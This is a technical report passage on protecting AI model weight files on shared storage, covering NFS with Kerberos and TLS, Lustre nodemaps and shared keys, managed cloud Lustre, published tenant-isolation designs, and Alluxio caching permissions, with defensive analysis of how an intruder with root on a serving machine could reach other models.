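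3. The machine sends the service ticket to the NFS server, which decrypts it and starts a session for `model01`.
4. Each read request in the session carries a checksum made with the temporary key. The NFS server verifies the checksum, looks up the UID and groups of `model01` in its own records, and applies the file's permissions.

The client can no longer set the UID. Root on the machine can switch to UID 2002 locally, but it can't open a session as that user without a ticket for the account. A stray test machine with a listed address can't gain access either, because it has no key. The server looks up the groups, so the AUTH_SYS limit of 16 further groups does not apply.

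Linux offers three levels of Kerberos protection for NFS. With `krb5`, the server authenticates each request, but the file contents cross the network unprotected. `krb5i` adds a checksum that reveals tampering, and `krb5p` encrypts the contents. The operator must also remove AUTH_SYS from the export's list of accepted methods. Oracle's *Considerations for Security* warns against enabling both AUTH_SYS and Kerberos on one export, because users can then mount it without Kerberos. For clients that still need AUTH_SYS, it recommends a separate export limited to a short list of addresses.

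An intruder with root on a client can still read every keytab and cached ticket on that machine and act as the accounts they belong to. A stolen ticket expires, usually within a day, but a stolen keytab works until an administrator changes the account's key, and the intruder can copy it to another machine. If engineers log in to investigate a compromised machine and their tickets give wider access than the serving engine has, the intruder gains that access too.

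For this reason, a single service account for the whole fleet undoes most of the benefit. Its keytab would be on all 1,200 machines, and root on any one of them could read all 12 models, just as under AUTH_SYS. Traffic would be better protected and outsiders would find it harder to get in, but the main threat to this fleet is an intruder already on a serving machine. A separate account for each model helps only if each machine holds just the key for the model it serves. If a machine holds all 12 keys so that it can switch models quickly, root on that machine can still read all 12 models.

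It is probably best to give each machine its own account. The administrator puts the account in the group for the model that the machine currently serves, and makes the weight files readable by that group. To move a machine to another model, the administrator changes its group in the central records and leaves the export list alone. If a machine is compromised, disabling its account cuts it off once its current session ends, without affecting the other 1,199. The drawback is the burden that Myklebust and Lever describe of supplying a key to every client, including those that exist for only a few hours.

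### TLS with certificates on both sides

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind secure web pages, can also protect NFS connections. Myklebust and Lever define two ways to use it. In one, only the server presents a certificate, so the client can verify the server's identity but remains anonymous. In the other, often called mutual TLS, the client must present a certificate too.

In April 2022, Lever posted prototype code that gave the Linux NFS client encryption without a client certificate. He described this as protecting "the weak security of AUTH_SYS". Trond Myklebust, who maintains that client and co-wrote RFC 9289 with Lever, objected in *Prototype implementation of RPC-with-TLS* (Myklebust, 2022) that encryption only stops others from tampering in transit with the user numbers that AUTH_SYS sends. The client could still lie about its address and its users. He thought it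 better to recommend Kerberos to anyone able to run it.

Section 6.3 of RFC 9289 says that if the client is anonymous, the server still acts on unauthenticated requests, which it describes as a critical security exposure. The RFC recommends mutual TLS whenever AUTH_SYS is in use, so that the server can use the client machine's proven identity to decide whether to accept the UIDs and GIDs it sends.

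Certificates stop a stranger who takes a listed address, because the stranger can't produce one. They do little against root on a real serving machine, which has a genuine certificate and may send false UIDs. RFC 9289 states that a server can't use the certificate to authenticate users, since one client may send requests for many users over the same connection. It also warns that privileged users on the client may be able to obtain the certificate's secret key. An intruder with root could then impersonate the machine from elsewhere until the operator revoked the certificate. The standard says servers should end open sessions when that happens.

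On Linux, the operator has to explicitly require mutual TLS. Even after TLS is set up, an export by default accepts clients with a certificate, clients with encryption only, and clients with neither. Setting `xprtsec=mtls` on the export limits access to clients with a certificate. Clients should also be configured to require TLS, because the initial request for it is unencrypted, and an attacker on the network could make the server appear not to support TLS.

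Mutual TLS works well with the server-chosen UIDs of `all_squash`, whose weakness is that they rely on client addresses. Requiring a certificate keeps out machines from outside the fleet, but it may not stop one serving machine from posing as another. The Linux export entry still selects clients by address, and `mtls` by itself only requires an acceptable certificate. RFC 9289 allows servers to check other properties of the certificate, which could prevent this impersonation in products that support such checks.

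An operator can also combine TLS with Kerberos, so that TLS encrypts the connection and authenticates the machine while Kerberos authenticates the user. RFC 9289 recommends turning off Kerberos's own encryption and integrity protection in that case, since TLS already provides both.

Many GPU clusters can't use RPC-with-TLS on their fastest path because they run NFS over RDMA, in which network cards move data directly between the memories of two machines with little work for the processor. RFC 9289 covers only TCP and UDP. It notes that RDMA traffic could be protected at a lower layer, but leaves the mechanism and the exchange of certificates to later work. Their operators would have to choose between RDMA and RPC-with-TLS, or encrypt the network beneath NFS.

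Encryption may also slow model loading. Plain `krb5` should have little effect, because it adds a checksum to each request but doesn't process the file contents. `krb5i`, `krb5p` and TLS process every byte. A client that reads at 6.4 GB/s, the rate NVIDIA reached on its striped Lustre files, loads a 1 TB model in about 156 seconds. If encryption held the same client to a hypothetical 2 GB/s, loading would take 500 seconds. The real rate depends on the processor, the cipher, the number of connections and any encryption hardware in the network card, so an operator should time a cold load of one of its own models under each setting. Myklebust and Lever expect hardware acceleration to be more practical for TLS than for Kerberos encryption, because so many other protocols use TLS.

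### Flaws in the server's own code

All of these controls run on the NFS server, so an intruder who takes over the server can bypass them. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found two flaws in NFS server code.

One flaw, CVE-2026-4747, was in the part of FreeBSD, a Unix system, that checks Kerberos requests. The code copied part of each incoming request into a memory buffer without checking that it would fit. Anything too long overwrote neighbouring memory in the operating system's kernel, which an attacker could use to run code there. Anthropic's *Unauthenticated remote code execution via svc_rpc_gss_validate stack overflow* traces the fault to the code's original 2008 version and reports a working remote attack that gained root on the server. Only servers that had loaded the kernel module for Kerberos were vulnerable.

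The sources conflict on whether an attacker had to log in first. Anthropic's report states that no login was necessary. FreeBSD's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) agrees in its description of the problem, but its impact statement refers to "an authenticated user". The description is more convincing because, according to Anthropic, the code makes the faulty copy before it checks the request's signature. Operators should assume that any machine able to send packets to the server could attack it.

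FreeBSD released a fix on 25 March 2026, six days after Anthropic's report. The corrected versions are 15.0 at patch level 5, 14.4 at patch level 1, 14.3 at patch level 10 and 13.5 at patch level 11. Owners of storage appliances built on FreeBSD depend on the manufacturer to say whether a product contains the affected code and when an update is due.

The other flaw was in the Linux NFS server. For version 4.0 of the protocol, the server keeps a copy of its latest reply in case the client repeats the request. The buffer for this copy was 112 bytes, enough for a reply about opening a file. A reply refusing a file lock could reach 1,056 bytes, and the server copied it without checking the length. Anthropic's *NFSD* reports that an attacker could overwrite 944 bytes of kernel memory with chosen content, without logging in, from any machine that could reach an NFSv4.0 export. The report demonstrates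 memory corruption but, unlike the FreeBSD report, not a complete takeover.

The mistake dates from 2003, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability*. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini found it by having Claude Code, the company's programming agent, examine the kernel's source files one at a time. The Linux developers released a patch on 15 March 2026, three weeks after his report. Lever's changes for Linux 7.1 also let the server set aside more memory when a reply exceeds the usual space.

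The Kerberos feature in the FreeBSD case added code that an attacker could reach, but a server that accepts AUTH_SYS gives root on a client the same weight files without any flaw. The case therefore does not show that Kerberos makes a server less safe. More flaws like this are likely to turn up. InfoQ reports that Carlini had several hundred more kernel crashes that he had not had time to check. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct.

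Operators therefore need to be able to update a storage server within days, which is awkward when 1,200 machines load their models from it. They can also switch off NFSv4.0 if every client supports a later version, and leave the Kerberos module unloaded on servers that don't use it. Putting the most sensitive model on a separate storage server, behind a firewall that admits only the machines serving that model, would keep the other 1,100 machines from reaching such a flaw on that server.

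## How Lustre separates groups of client machines

A Lustre server, like an NFS server that accepts AUTH_SYS, normally accepts whatever UID the client sends. But Lustre's nodemap feature can group clients by address, confine each group to a directory, and translate the group's UIDs on the server. If each model has its own group, an intruder with root on a serving machine can read only that machine's model, unless the machine can impersonate a member of another group. To prevent impersonation, the operator needs either secret keys or a network that stops machines from changing their addresses.

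### Servers and clients

A Lustre filesystem has metadata servers, object storage servers that hold file contents, and a management server that stores the configuration, including the addresses of the other servers. A typical filesystem at the Sanger Institute, a genomics research centre near Cambridge, has six object storage servers. In *Lustre 2.18 and Beyond*, Dilger (2026), Lustre's principal architect, describes systems with hundreds of object storage servers and tens of thousands of clients, and lists xAI and NVIDIA among the operators of the largest.

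On a serving machine, the Lustre client is a module in the operating system's kernel. It reads a weight file in three steps:

1. The module asks a metadata server to open the file, and sends the user's UID and GID with the request.
2. The metadata server compares these numbers with the file's permissions. If they allow reading, it returns the file's layout, a list of where the pieces are.
3. The module reads the pieces directly from the object storage servers, many at a time.

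By default, Lustre doesn't verify that the UID in step 1 is genuine. The Sanger Institute considers file permissions adequate for users of its computing cluster because they don't have root. But its other users run their own virtual machines, where they have root and "can therefore switch to any user or group at will". An intruder with root on a serving machine can do the same.

Step 3 may involve less checking than step 2. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) describes work for release 2.17 and later that labels each stored piece with its file's owner, so that Lustre can check the piece against a group's permitted IDs. This suggests that object storage servers have so far relied mainly on the metadata server's decision. If so, a modified client that obtained a piece's identifier some other way might bypass the file's permissions.

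### The network identifier

Lustre identifies a client by its network identifier, or NID, such as `10.20.0.17@tcp0`. The part before the `@` is usually an IP address, and the part after it names a Lustre network. One filesystem can serve several Lustre networks, such as `tcp0` over Ethernet and `o2ib0` over InfiniBand, a fast network common in GPU clusters.

When a client connects, the servers look up its NID to find its nodemap. *Lustre Dynamic Nodemap* (Buisson, 2024) points out that clients have no information about nodemaps, which are defined on the management server. A client therefore can't choose a group by name, and root on the client can't edit the rules, but root can change the client's address.

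### What a nodemap does

The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026), a talk at that year's Lustre User Group meeting, sets up a filesystem for several customers, or tenants. These are the main settings for `tenant1`:

```
addresses    10.100.101.[0-255]@tcp101
fileset      /tenants/tenant1
offset       100,000, for client IDs 0 to 99,999
admin        1
trusted      0
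map_mode     projid
```

The servers apply them in this order:

1. **Match the address.** A client at 10.100.101.20 on network `tcp101` belongs to `tenant1`. Address ranges can't overlap, so a NID never belongs to two nodemaps. Clients that match no range go into the default nodemap, which the talk sets to refuse all mounts.
2. **Confine the client to a directory.** The fileset makes `/tenants/tenant1` look like the top of the filesystem, so the client doesn't see the directories of other tenants.
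3. **Translate the user numbers.** The servers convert each UID, GID and project ID to the number they use on disk. A project ID is a third number on each file, which Lustre mainly uses for storage quotas.
4. **Treat root.** With `admin` set to 0, root is squashed like any other unmapped user. With 1, root is exempt from squashing, although the offset still applies.

The operator also has to activate nodemap for the whole filesystem. Vef and Buisson warn that if a nodemap is inactive or has no fileset, it does not restrict which directories its clients can access.

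The talk shows how easily an operator could miss this. Its summary of `tenant1` includes the fileset, but none of the commands on the slide sets it. One command also applies a setting to `tenant2` in the middle of configuring `tenant1`, presumably by mistake. An operator who copied the commands would get the translated user numbers without the directory restriction, so tenants could see each other's directories and read any file with mode 0644 in a directory open to everyone. After setting up a nodemap, an operator should mount the filesystem from a machine in the group and check which directories appear.

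### Where UIDs 0 and 2001 end up

*Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) includes a flow chart of the ID translation. Its steps test whether the ID is root's, whether `admin` is on, whether translation is enabled for that type of ID, whether the group is trusted, and whether the ID has its own entry in a mapping table. An ID that fails these tests becomes the group's squash ID. The last step adds the offset.

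In the talk's example, `map_mode` enables the mapping table only for project IDs. UIDs therefore go straight to the last step:

| ID on the client | Before the offset | On the filesystem |
|---|---|---|
| UID 0 (root) | 0 | 100,000 |
| UID 2001 | 2001 | 102,001 |
| Any project ID | 0, the squash value | 100,000 |

The talk's other commands are consistent with these results. They set the owner and group of the tenant's directory to 100,000, so that root on the tenant's machines owns it, and also set its project ID to 100,000. Under `tenant2`, whose offset is 200,000, client UID 2001 becomes 202,001. Offset ranges can't overlap, so a user of one tenant can't match the owner of another tenant's file. Buisson's example sets `trusted` to 1 instead of 0, but the UIDs are the same because `trusted` only skips the mapping table.

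Root is still powerful inside `tenant1`. The talk's configuration gives it the `local_admin` role, which preserves root's special rights after translation, so that customers can manage their own users. Even without that role, root could switch to client UID 2001 and read the files of user 102,001, because the offset separates tenants from each other but not the users within a tenant.

The offset first appeared in Lustre 2.17, so operators of older releases should not reuse the `admin` setting. Without the offset, `admin=1` leaves root as user 0 on the filesystem, with full root rights to everything its clients can reach.

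### One nodemap per model

The talk is about customers who administer their own machines. A serving machine only has to read one model, so its nodemap can be stricter. For the invented fleet of 1,200 machines and 12 models, each model could have a nodemap with settings like these:

| Setting | Value for the first model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | The 100 or so machines that serve it | Other machines can't join by default |
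| Fileset | `/models/model-01`, read-only | One visible model, no changes |
| `admin` | 0 | Root has no exemption |
| `trusted` | 0 | The client's own IDs don't count |
| `squash_uid`, `squash_gid` | 2001, 3001 | Every user becomes the model's account |
| `deny_unknown` | 0 | Squashed users can still read |

With no mapping table or offset, Lustre changes every UID from these machines to 2001, as NFS's `all_squash` would with a chosen UID. The Sanger Institute uses the same technique. In its demonstration, root on a virtual machine created two files and tried to give one to another user, but on the server both belonged to the project's shared account.

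Most of these features work on old installations. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre 2.9.0 Changelog* lists UID translation and directory restrictions. Lustre 2.17 added read-only filesets and the option of giving one nodemap several filesets. An operator could use an extra read-only fileset for files that every model needs.

Operators can also limit what each group may do beyond ordinary reading and writing. Lustre gives every file an internal identifier, similar to an NFS file handle, and the `byfid_ops` role allows operations that use this identifier instead of a path. The `chlg_ops` role gives access to the log of changes across the filesystem. Serving machines don't need either role. Vef and Buisson's sample nodemap has both, while `tenant1` has neither.

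Lustre 2.17 has two ways to cut off client machines. Setting `deny_mount` on a nodemap rejects new mounts but leaves existing ones working, so it won't stop an intruder who is already reading files. Banning a machine's network identifier (NID) also blocks file requests from an existing mount, and the operator can lift the ban at once if it was a false alarm. Since the ban applies to an address, a machine that can change its address may escape it.

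Fleets that often move machines between models could use dynamic nodemaps, which exist only in the servers' memory. A dynamic nodemap refines a permanent parent, and its fileset must lie within the parent's. A single parent for all 12 models' nodemaps would therefore cover all 12 directories. A server restart deletes dynamic nodemaps, so it could return every machine to that broad group. A parent that blocks mounts would be safer. Lustre Wiki's *Lustre 2.17.0 Changelog* includes a change that lets a parent allow its children to override such a block, which seems to make this design possible.

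### Forged addresses and shared keys

Nodemap has the same weakness as NFS's `all_squash` with a separate UID for each client address. If root on a machine in the first model's group changes the machine's address to one in the second model's range, the servers show that machine the second model's directory and treat every user on it as the owner of the directory's files.

One defence is a shared secret key, or SSK, which Lustre has supported since 2.9. The operator creates a key for each nodemap and installs it on the servers and on that group's clients. Buisson explains how the servers use it when a client connects:

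1. The client reads the nodemap's name from its key file and sends a hash of it, a fixed-length code computed from the name.
2. The server finds the nodemap that matches the client's NID.
3. The server uses that nodemap's key to verify a code that the client computed with its own key. The code also covers the hash of the name.

A machine with a forged address fails at the last step because the server checks the machine's code against the second model's key, and the machine has only the first model's key.

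An intruder with root can copy the key, as with a Kerberos keytab, so each machine should hold only the key for its own model. After a break-in, the operator has to replace that key on the servers and on the roughly 100 machines that use it. In the sample key on Buisson's slides, sessions expire after seven days, so an operator who withdraws a key should also ban the machine instead of waiting for its session to end.

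SSK can also encrypt traffic between clients and servers, though this reduces speed. A nodemap works without SSK, so an operator can easily have filesets that look correct but no protection against forged addresses.

### Identifying a client by its key alone

If the client already sends the hash of its nodemap's name, the server could use that hash instead of the NID to find the nodemap. Buisson presented this option, `gss_identification`, in 2025. When it is on, a nodemap can't have any address ranges, and the servers accept any client that proves it has the key. A client gains nothing by sending another group's hash, because the server checks the client's code against that group's key.

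According to Buisson's *In The Works*, the main benefit is that the operator can move a machine to another tenant by changing its key, without editing the nodemap. Support for several keys on one client would also let a machine mount the directories of several tenants, which is useful when containers from different tenants share the machine.

The drawback is that a stolen key works from any address that can reach the servers. Under the older method, the thief also needs an address in the group's range. This requirement adds little protection on a network where machines can choose their addresses, but a lot where the switches prevent it. Operators who adopt the new option should keep firewall rules that admit only their own serving machines. They can still ban individual addresses, because the servers check the ban list after verifying the key.

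Lustre 2.17.0 does not include key-only identification. Its changelog lists several improvements to SSK, such as loading a key automatically from the mount point, but not LU-19079, which adds the option. The Lustre Collective's talk lists the option under "2.18+", and Dilger also groups it with the 2.18 features. Jones (2026), in *Community Release Update*, gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for 2.18. In late August, 2.17.0 was still the newest version in Jones's release announcements.

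Many sites will not have even the 2.17 features for some time. Jones reports that 2.15 was clearly the most common production version in an early 2026 survey of 47 Lustre users. Sites on 2.15 can use address ranges, filesets, UID translation and SSK, but would need to upgrade for ID offsets, read-only filesets and bans.

### Managed Lustre in the cloud

Cloud providers offer Lustre as a service, and their guides to root access describe permissive defaults. According to Google Cloud's *IP-based access control*, a new filesystem has no root squash. The operator can enable it through the command line or the API, but not the web console. Even then, a squashed user can read and execute files by default and needs more rights only to write.

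Google describes the checks as "best effort", not a security guarantee. As the main barrier, it recommends firewall rules that admit only trusted virtual machines. It also warns about IP forwarding, a setting that lets a virtual machine send traffic under another machine's address and so escape root squash. An organisation can prohibit IP forwarding with a policy.

AWS's *Lustre root squash* describes a similar arrangement for Amazon FSx for Lustre. Root squash is off by default on a new filesystem. An operator turns it on by choosing a non-zero UID and GID for root, and can exempt certain clients by NID, but a machine that took over an exempt address would have full root access. Oracle's *Updating File System Root Squash Configuration* also gives "None" as the default.

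Root squash is worth turning on, but as on NFS, root can get around it by switching to the owner's UID. For unreleased models, the firewall around the filesystem matters more, because if it admits the whole fleet, every machine can reach every model on the filesystem.

Google engineers and other Lustre developers are working on GSSIAM, a method that fits cloud permission systems better. *Managed Lustre* (Wang, 2026) describes how a client presents an identity token when it mounts the filesystem and an external service verifies the token. The servers then tie the connection to one project ID and refuse access to files with any other project ID. Root on the client can't change the project ID, because the servers ignore any project ID the client claims.

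If each model had its own project ID and each machine had an identity for only one model, GSSIAM would limit a theft from one machine to that machine's model. To keep reads fast, GSSIAM doesn't sign or encrypt requests after the initial check, so it relies on the network to prevent others from tampering with the connection. Wang expected GSSIAM to be included in a Lustre 2.18 release.

### Uppsala, the Sanger Institute and Cambridge-1

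Three research sites have published how they separated tenants, and two of them relied on the network instead of keys. At Uppsala University's computing centre, researchers had root inside their virtual machines, and the centre had no strong authentication for Lustre. The filesystem had to support up to 200 tenants and deliver at least 24 GB/s. *Multi-tenancy* (Buisson, Favre-Bulle and Mansfield, 2018) describes the solution, which used Lustre 2.10.

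Each tenant had its own virtual network (VLAN) and at least one small virtual machine acting as a router. The router connected that VLAN to the storage under its own Lustre network name, such as `tcp2101`, and the nodemap matched clients by that name. A researcher with root could change a virtual machine's address but couldn't move the machine to another tenant's VLAN, because the cloud software set the VLAN from outside the machine.

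Buisson and colleagues measured the speed of each stage:

| Measurement | Direct connection | Through routers | Routers and nodemap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, GiB/s | 33.8 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| Writing, GiB/s | 31.1 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| File creations per second | 62,100 | 42,700 | 42,800 |
| File status checks per second | 277,800 | 202,900 | 201,000 |

Nodemap made almost no difference to performance. The routers reduced reading speed by about a fifth, but they ran on hosts whose combined network links could carry only about 28 GiB/s, so faster links might have reduced the loss. Passing through a router also added delay, which slowed file creation and status checks.

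The Sanger Institute's 2021 design gives each virtual machine a second network connection just for Lustre, with no virtual routers. The physical switches enforce rules in hardware that allow each network to reach only the right storage addresses. Each project has its own nodemap and a fileset that confines it to its directory. When the institute gave one physical machine both ordinary and restricted access, it found no significant difference in speed. The institute's general network policy lets virtual machines reach the computing cluster only through protocols in which the server authenticates the user, which rules out NFS.

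Setting up the nodemaps was harder, because the servers did not all end up with the same rules when the institute applied all of a nodemap's settings at once. Its script now sets the address range and basic access rules, waits until the other metadata servers have them, and then adds the fileset and UID mappings. For model weights, it would be safer to refuse access during that wait, so that no machine can mount the filesystem before its directory restriction is in place.

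The Sanger design also has limits that matter to a large fleet. At the time, the vendor supported only 32 nodemaps per filesystem, while the institute had almost 200 projects. That is enough for twelve models with one nodemap each, but a company that wanted a separate nodemap for every version of every model could soon run out. The design also doesn't separate users within a project, so everyone with access to a project's machines can read all its data.

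NVIDIA's Cambridge-1, a life sciences supercomputer with 80 DGX A100 machines, is the closest of the three to a serving fleet because it moved GPU machines between tenants. *Cambridge-1* (Traill, 2022) describes giving each tenant a nodemap, a fileset and an SSK key. Clients needed both the right key and the right NID to mount. The team did not encrypt traffic on the main network because encryption reduced throughput by 30–70%. They configured InfiniBand so that clients could reach the storage servers but not each other.

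Moving a machine into a tenant's nodemap took about 2.6 seconds in Traill's example, which is negligible next to the time a large model takes to load. But Lustre did not guarantee that rapid changes would take effect in order. If the software added a machine to a nodemap, removed it and added it again, the machine might or might not end up in it. In a fleet that serves models, this problem could leave a machine with access to a model it no longer serves. The team fixed the problem by queueing the changes for each machine and waiting for Lustre to confirm each one.

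Traill concluded that nodemap membership probably shouldn't depend on NIDs when a key is available, because an intruder with root can "trivially" forge a NID. Identifying clients by key alone would follow that advice and remove the need for the queues. He also reported that faults in the authentication software occasionally made mounts hang, so operators should test SSK under their own pattern of machine starts before relying on it.

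### Three ways to divide a filesystem

The Lustre Collective's talk distinguishes three ways to host several tenants. They differ in what an intruder has to defeat to reach another tenant's files:

| Tenancy model | What separates tenants | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of machines on a shared filesystem | Nodemap, fileset and usually separate networks | Tenants compete for speed, and strong authentication is optional |
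| Containers on shared machines and a shared filesystem | The container system, which gives each container its own directory | Separation depends entirely on container security |
| A separate filesystem and separate machines for each tenant | No shared storage or machines | More equipment and management, and capacity that is hard to reduce |

In the container model, every machine mounts the whole share and each container gets its own directory. Root on any machine can still read every model. Switching to groups of machines needs no new storage, but each machine can then serve only its group's model until the operator moves it to another group.

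A separate filesystem gives the strongest protection and probably makes sense for one or two especially valuable models. But a tenant's speed then depends on its storage capacity, and a 1 TB model needs little capacity even though 100 machines may read it at once. The operator would have to buy far more storage than the files fill or accept slower loading.

The talk also lists what Lustre still lacks for hosting several tenants. It has no per-tenant speed limits, and tenants can't use project IDs for their own purposes. Strong authentication and encryption of tenants' data need work, although SSK partly addresses authentication. Finally, a client, or a NID, can belong to only one tenant, but support for several keys on one client should remove that restriction.

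## Whose permissions a caching layer checks

An NFS or Lustre client sends the server the reader's UID, which the server often can't verify. A caching layer might not pass on the reader's identity at all. The open-source edition of Alluxio checks the permissions of the user who started the FUSE program, so every service that can use the mount has the same access. The cache also holds a credential for the object store behind it. An intruder who takes over the cache can use that credential to fetch models that no serving machine has loaded.

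### A read through Alluxio

Open-source Alluxio runs a FUSE program, AlluxioFuse, on each serving machine. A master server stores the file names and permissions, and workers store the cached data. The underlying storage is an object store such as Amazon S3, which holds files as objects in containers called buckets.

Suppose the weights are in an S3 bucket that Alluxio presents as `/mnt/models`, and AlluxioFuse runs under an account named `cache`. A serving engine with UID 2001 opens a weight file:

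1. The machine's kernel checks whether UID 2001 may use the mount at all. According to Alluxio's *FUSE-based POSIX API*, only the user who created the mount may use it by default. The `allow_other` option admits everyone.
2. The kernel passes the request to AlluxioFuse, which contacts the master as `cache`. The master checks whether `cache` may read the file.
3. AlluxioFuse requests the contents from a worker, again as `cache`. If the worker has a copy, it returns the data.
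4. If not, the worker fetches the data from S3 with the store credential. S3 checks what that credential allows.

The engine's own UID matters only in step 1. Alluxio's *POSIX API* states that the software checks all file permissions against "the user launching the AlluxioFuse process" and calls this a known limitation.

The kernel and AlluxioFuse can each keep local copies of recently read data, and a read served from one of these copies skips the later steps. Alluxio warns that one machine may keep reading a cached file after another machine has deleted it, so an operator who withdraws a model should also clear these local caches.

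The master doesn't verify the name `cache` either. In SIMPLE, the default login mode, the client supplies its own username, according to Alluxio's *Security*. Alibaba Cloud describes the same default for its managed version of Alluxio. The name normally comes from the operating system account, but a client setting can override it, so an ordinary user who can reach the master can run a client under any name, including that of Alluxio's super user. AUTH_SYS has the same weakness, but a Linux NFS server at least requires requests to come from a port that only root can use. Firewall rules should therefore prevent everything except the FUSE programs from reaching Alluxio's master and workers.

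Alluxio can also serve the cached files through a proxy that imitates S3. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-79787* (2026) reported that the proxy in open-source versions up to 2.9.5 doesn't verify request signatures by default. Anyone who can reach the proxy can impersonate any user and read, change or delete data. The record rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists no fixed version. A fleet that loads weights only through FUSE doesn't need the proxy and should turn it off.

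### Two services on one machine

Suppose one machine runs a chat service (UID 2001) that is allowed to use `model-01` and a coding service (UID 2002) that is allowed to use `model-02`. In Alluxio, each service's account owns its model's directory, and the files have mode 0640.

Neither service can enter a mount that belongs to `cache`, so the operator sets `allow_other`. The operator also has to let `cache` read both directories, which Alluxio's access lists allow. The permissions now look strict, but they don't separate the services:

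| Reader | File requested | Name the master checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service, UID 2001 | `model-01` | `cache` | Allowed |
| Chat service, UID 2001 | `model-02` | `cache` | Allowed |
| Coding service, UID 2002 | `model-01` | `cache` | Allowed |
| Monitoring program, UID 1500 | Either model | `cache` | Allowed |

None of these readers needs root. On an NFS share with the same file modes, the server would deny access to UID 1500 and prevent each service from reading the other's model. With this cache, an intruder who takes over a minor program on the machine can read both models.

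A directory listing won't reveal the problem. Under the default policy, AlluxioFuse shows `cache` as the owner of every file. An alternative policy shows the real owners and records who created each file, but it doesn't change whose permissions the master checks. Alluxio rates the alternative's security "Strong" and the default's "Weak", and *Release Notes* shows that version 2.9.0 changed the default from the strong policy to the weak one.

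FUSE's `default_permissions` option makes the kernel check the reader's UID against the owner and mode that the FUSE program reports. This check can't separate the services under the default policy, because every file appears to belong to `cache`. It might separate them under the strong policy, but an operator would have to test this.

A simpler remedy is to run a separate AlluxioFuse process for each service, under that service's account and without `allow_other`, and have it mount only that service's model directory. The kernel then keeps the coding service out of the chat service's mount, and the master checks the account doing the reading. This stops accidental access and simple misuse, but not an intruder in the chat service who can reach the master and runs another client under the coding service's name.

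Alluxio lets one account act for another if a list on the server allows it. This works only with clients for Hadoop, a data-processing system, so AlluxioFuse can't use it to pass on the name of the user reading a file.

### The credential for the object store

Programs that read through Alluxio don't need a key to the object store because Alluxio holds one. This keeps the key out of application code, but it also means that an intruder on a cache server can fetch anything the key gives access to, whether or not it is cached.

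Suppose the bucket holds the fleet's 12 models and 40 unreleased checkpoints, which are saved versions of models still in training. No serving machine loads a checkpoint, so none is in the cache. If the cache's key can read the whole bucket, an intruder with root on one worker can still download all 52. File permissions in Alluxio don't prevent this, because the intruder uses the key to read from the store directly.

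Alluxio accepts S3 keys in several places, and the convenient ones tend to apply broadly. Alluxio's *Amazon AWS S3*, for the open-source edition, puts the key in the main configuration file in its basic example, though an operator can also give each mounted bucket or directory its own key. For the enterprise edition, Alluxio's *Amazon S3* recommends one set of keys in the cluster's configuration "for simplicity", which every S3 mount without its own keys inherits. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, it recommends attaching the S3 permissions to the machines' role. This avoids storing a key in a file where it could be stolen, but anyone with root access to any of those machines can use the role.

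In the enterprise edition, workers normally run on the same machines as the programs that read the data. An intruder with root on a serving machine then also controls a cache worker and any copies on its disk, without breaking into a separate server. The FUSE program reads directly from the store when a worker is unavailable, so it too needs a way to use a store credential.

The caching layer's credential may also carry write access. Alluxio creates empty objects in S3 to speed up directory listings, and the open-source edition can do this even when a user only lists a directory. An operator who grants write access for this purpose lets an intruder replace the original weights for the whole fleet. Operators can turn this feature off in both editions, which lets a serving cache use a read-only key.

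### What happens to the original permissions

Object stores generally have no Unix owner, group or mode for a caching layer to copy. Apache Hadoop's *Hadoop-AWS module* explains that it isn't feasible to keep file ownership and permissions in S3. In the version it describes, Hadoop's S3 connector reports mode 666 for every file but doesn't enforce it, and access depends on the AWS credential.

S3 has no Unix file permissions, so open-source Alluxio derives them from the AWS account behind the access key and that account's access to the bucket. It sets the account as the owner and group of every file. If the account has read-only access to the bucket, files and directories get mode 0500. With full access, they get 0700. Alluxio ignores access rules on individual objects, so a model that the company has restricted within the bucket appears with the same permissions as the other files there.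 S3 still refuses to supply an object that the key may not read, but if the key may read it, the cache does not preserve the restriction on other users.

Changes don't travel back either. An administrator who tightens a file's mode in Alluxio changes nothing in S3.

The modes that Alluxio chooses are strict, which gives operators a reason to loosen them. In Alluxio's example, a program running as `presto` can't read a mount owned by `john`. The suggested fixes are to mark the mount as shared, which gives all users read, write and execute rights, or to choose a new default mode. For weights, an operator could set the mode to 0550 and map the AWS account to a suitable Alluxio name. That name also becomes the group, so only members of that group could read the weights.

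The problem remains even if the underlying store has its own user permissions. When Alluxio caches files from HDFS, Hadoop's filesystem, the administrator grants access to the account that runs Alluxio, according to Alluxio's *Apache Ranger Integration*. HDFS still enforces its rules, but it checks that account rather than the user's.

### Alluxio's enterprise edition

The enterprise edition has diverged from the open-source one. It has no master server, and the workers divide the file information among themselves. Alluxio's *Release Notes* for this edition list version 3.9-17.1.2, dated 15 November 2026. It offers stronger security, although most of the new controls don't cover FUSE:

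| Control | Reading through the S3 interface | Reading through Hadoop | Reading through FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login with a signed token | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Central access rules | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| User shown in the sample log | Named user | Named user | `anonymous` |

With token login, an identity provider such as Okta issues a signed token that identifies the user. Alluxio's *Authentication* describes how Alluxio verifies the token's signature and expiry time, and lists the S3, Hadoop and management interfaces as the ones that support this login. Alluxio's *Authorization* describes how Alluxio then uses Apache Ranger, a separate access-rule manager, to decide which users may read which paths. These rules apply to paths in Alluxio, not to the objects in S3, so they don't restrict someone who has the store key.

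The documentation on FUSE is inconsistent. The enterprise edition's *POSIX API* guide directs readers to a page called "Enabling Authorization for FUSE", but the authorization guide covers reads only through S3 and Hadoop. The sample FUSE entry in Alluxio's *Audit Log* lists the user as `anonymous`, with no group or client address. The user is still anonymous in a later copy. An operator should assume that the edition doesn't check individual FUSE readers' permissions until a test on the installed version shows that it does.

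By default, a FUSE mount in this edition exposes every directory in Alluxio, and several containers on a machine share one FUSE process. Operators can limit a container to one subdirectory with the `mountPath` setting. The setting hides the other directories from the container but doesn't limit what the shared process can read, so the protection depends on the container's isolation.

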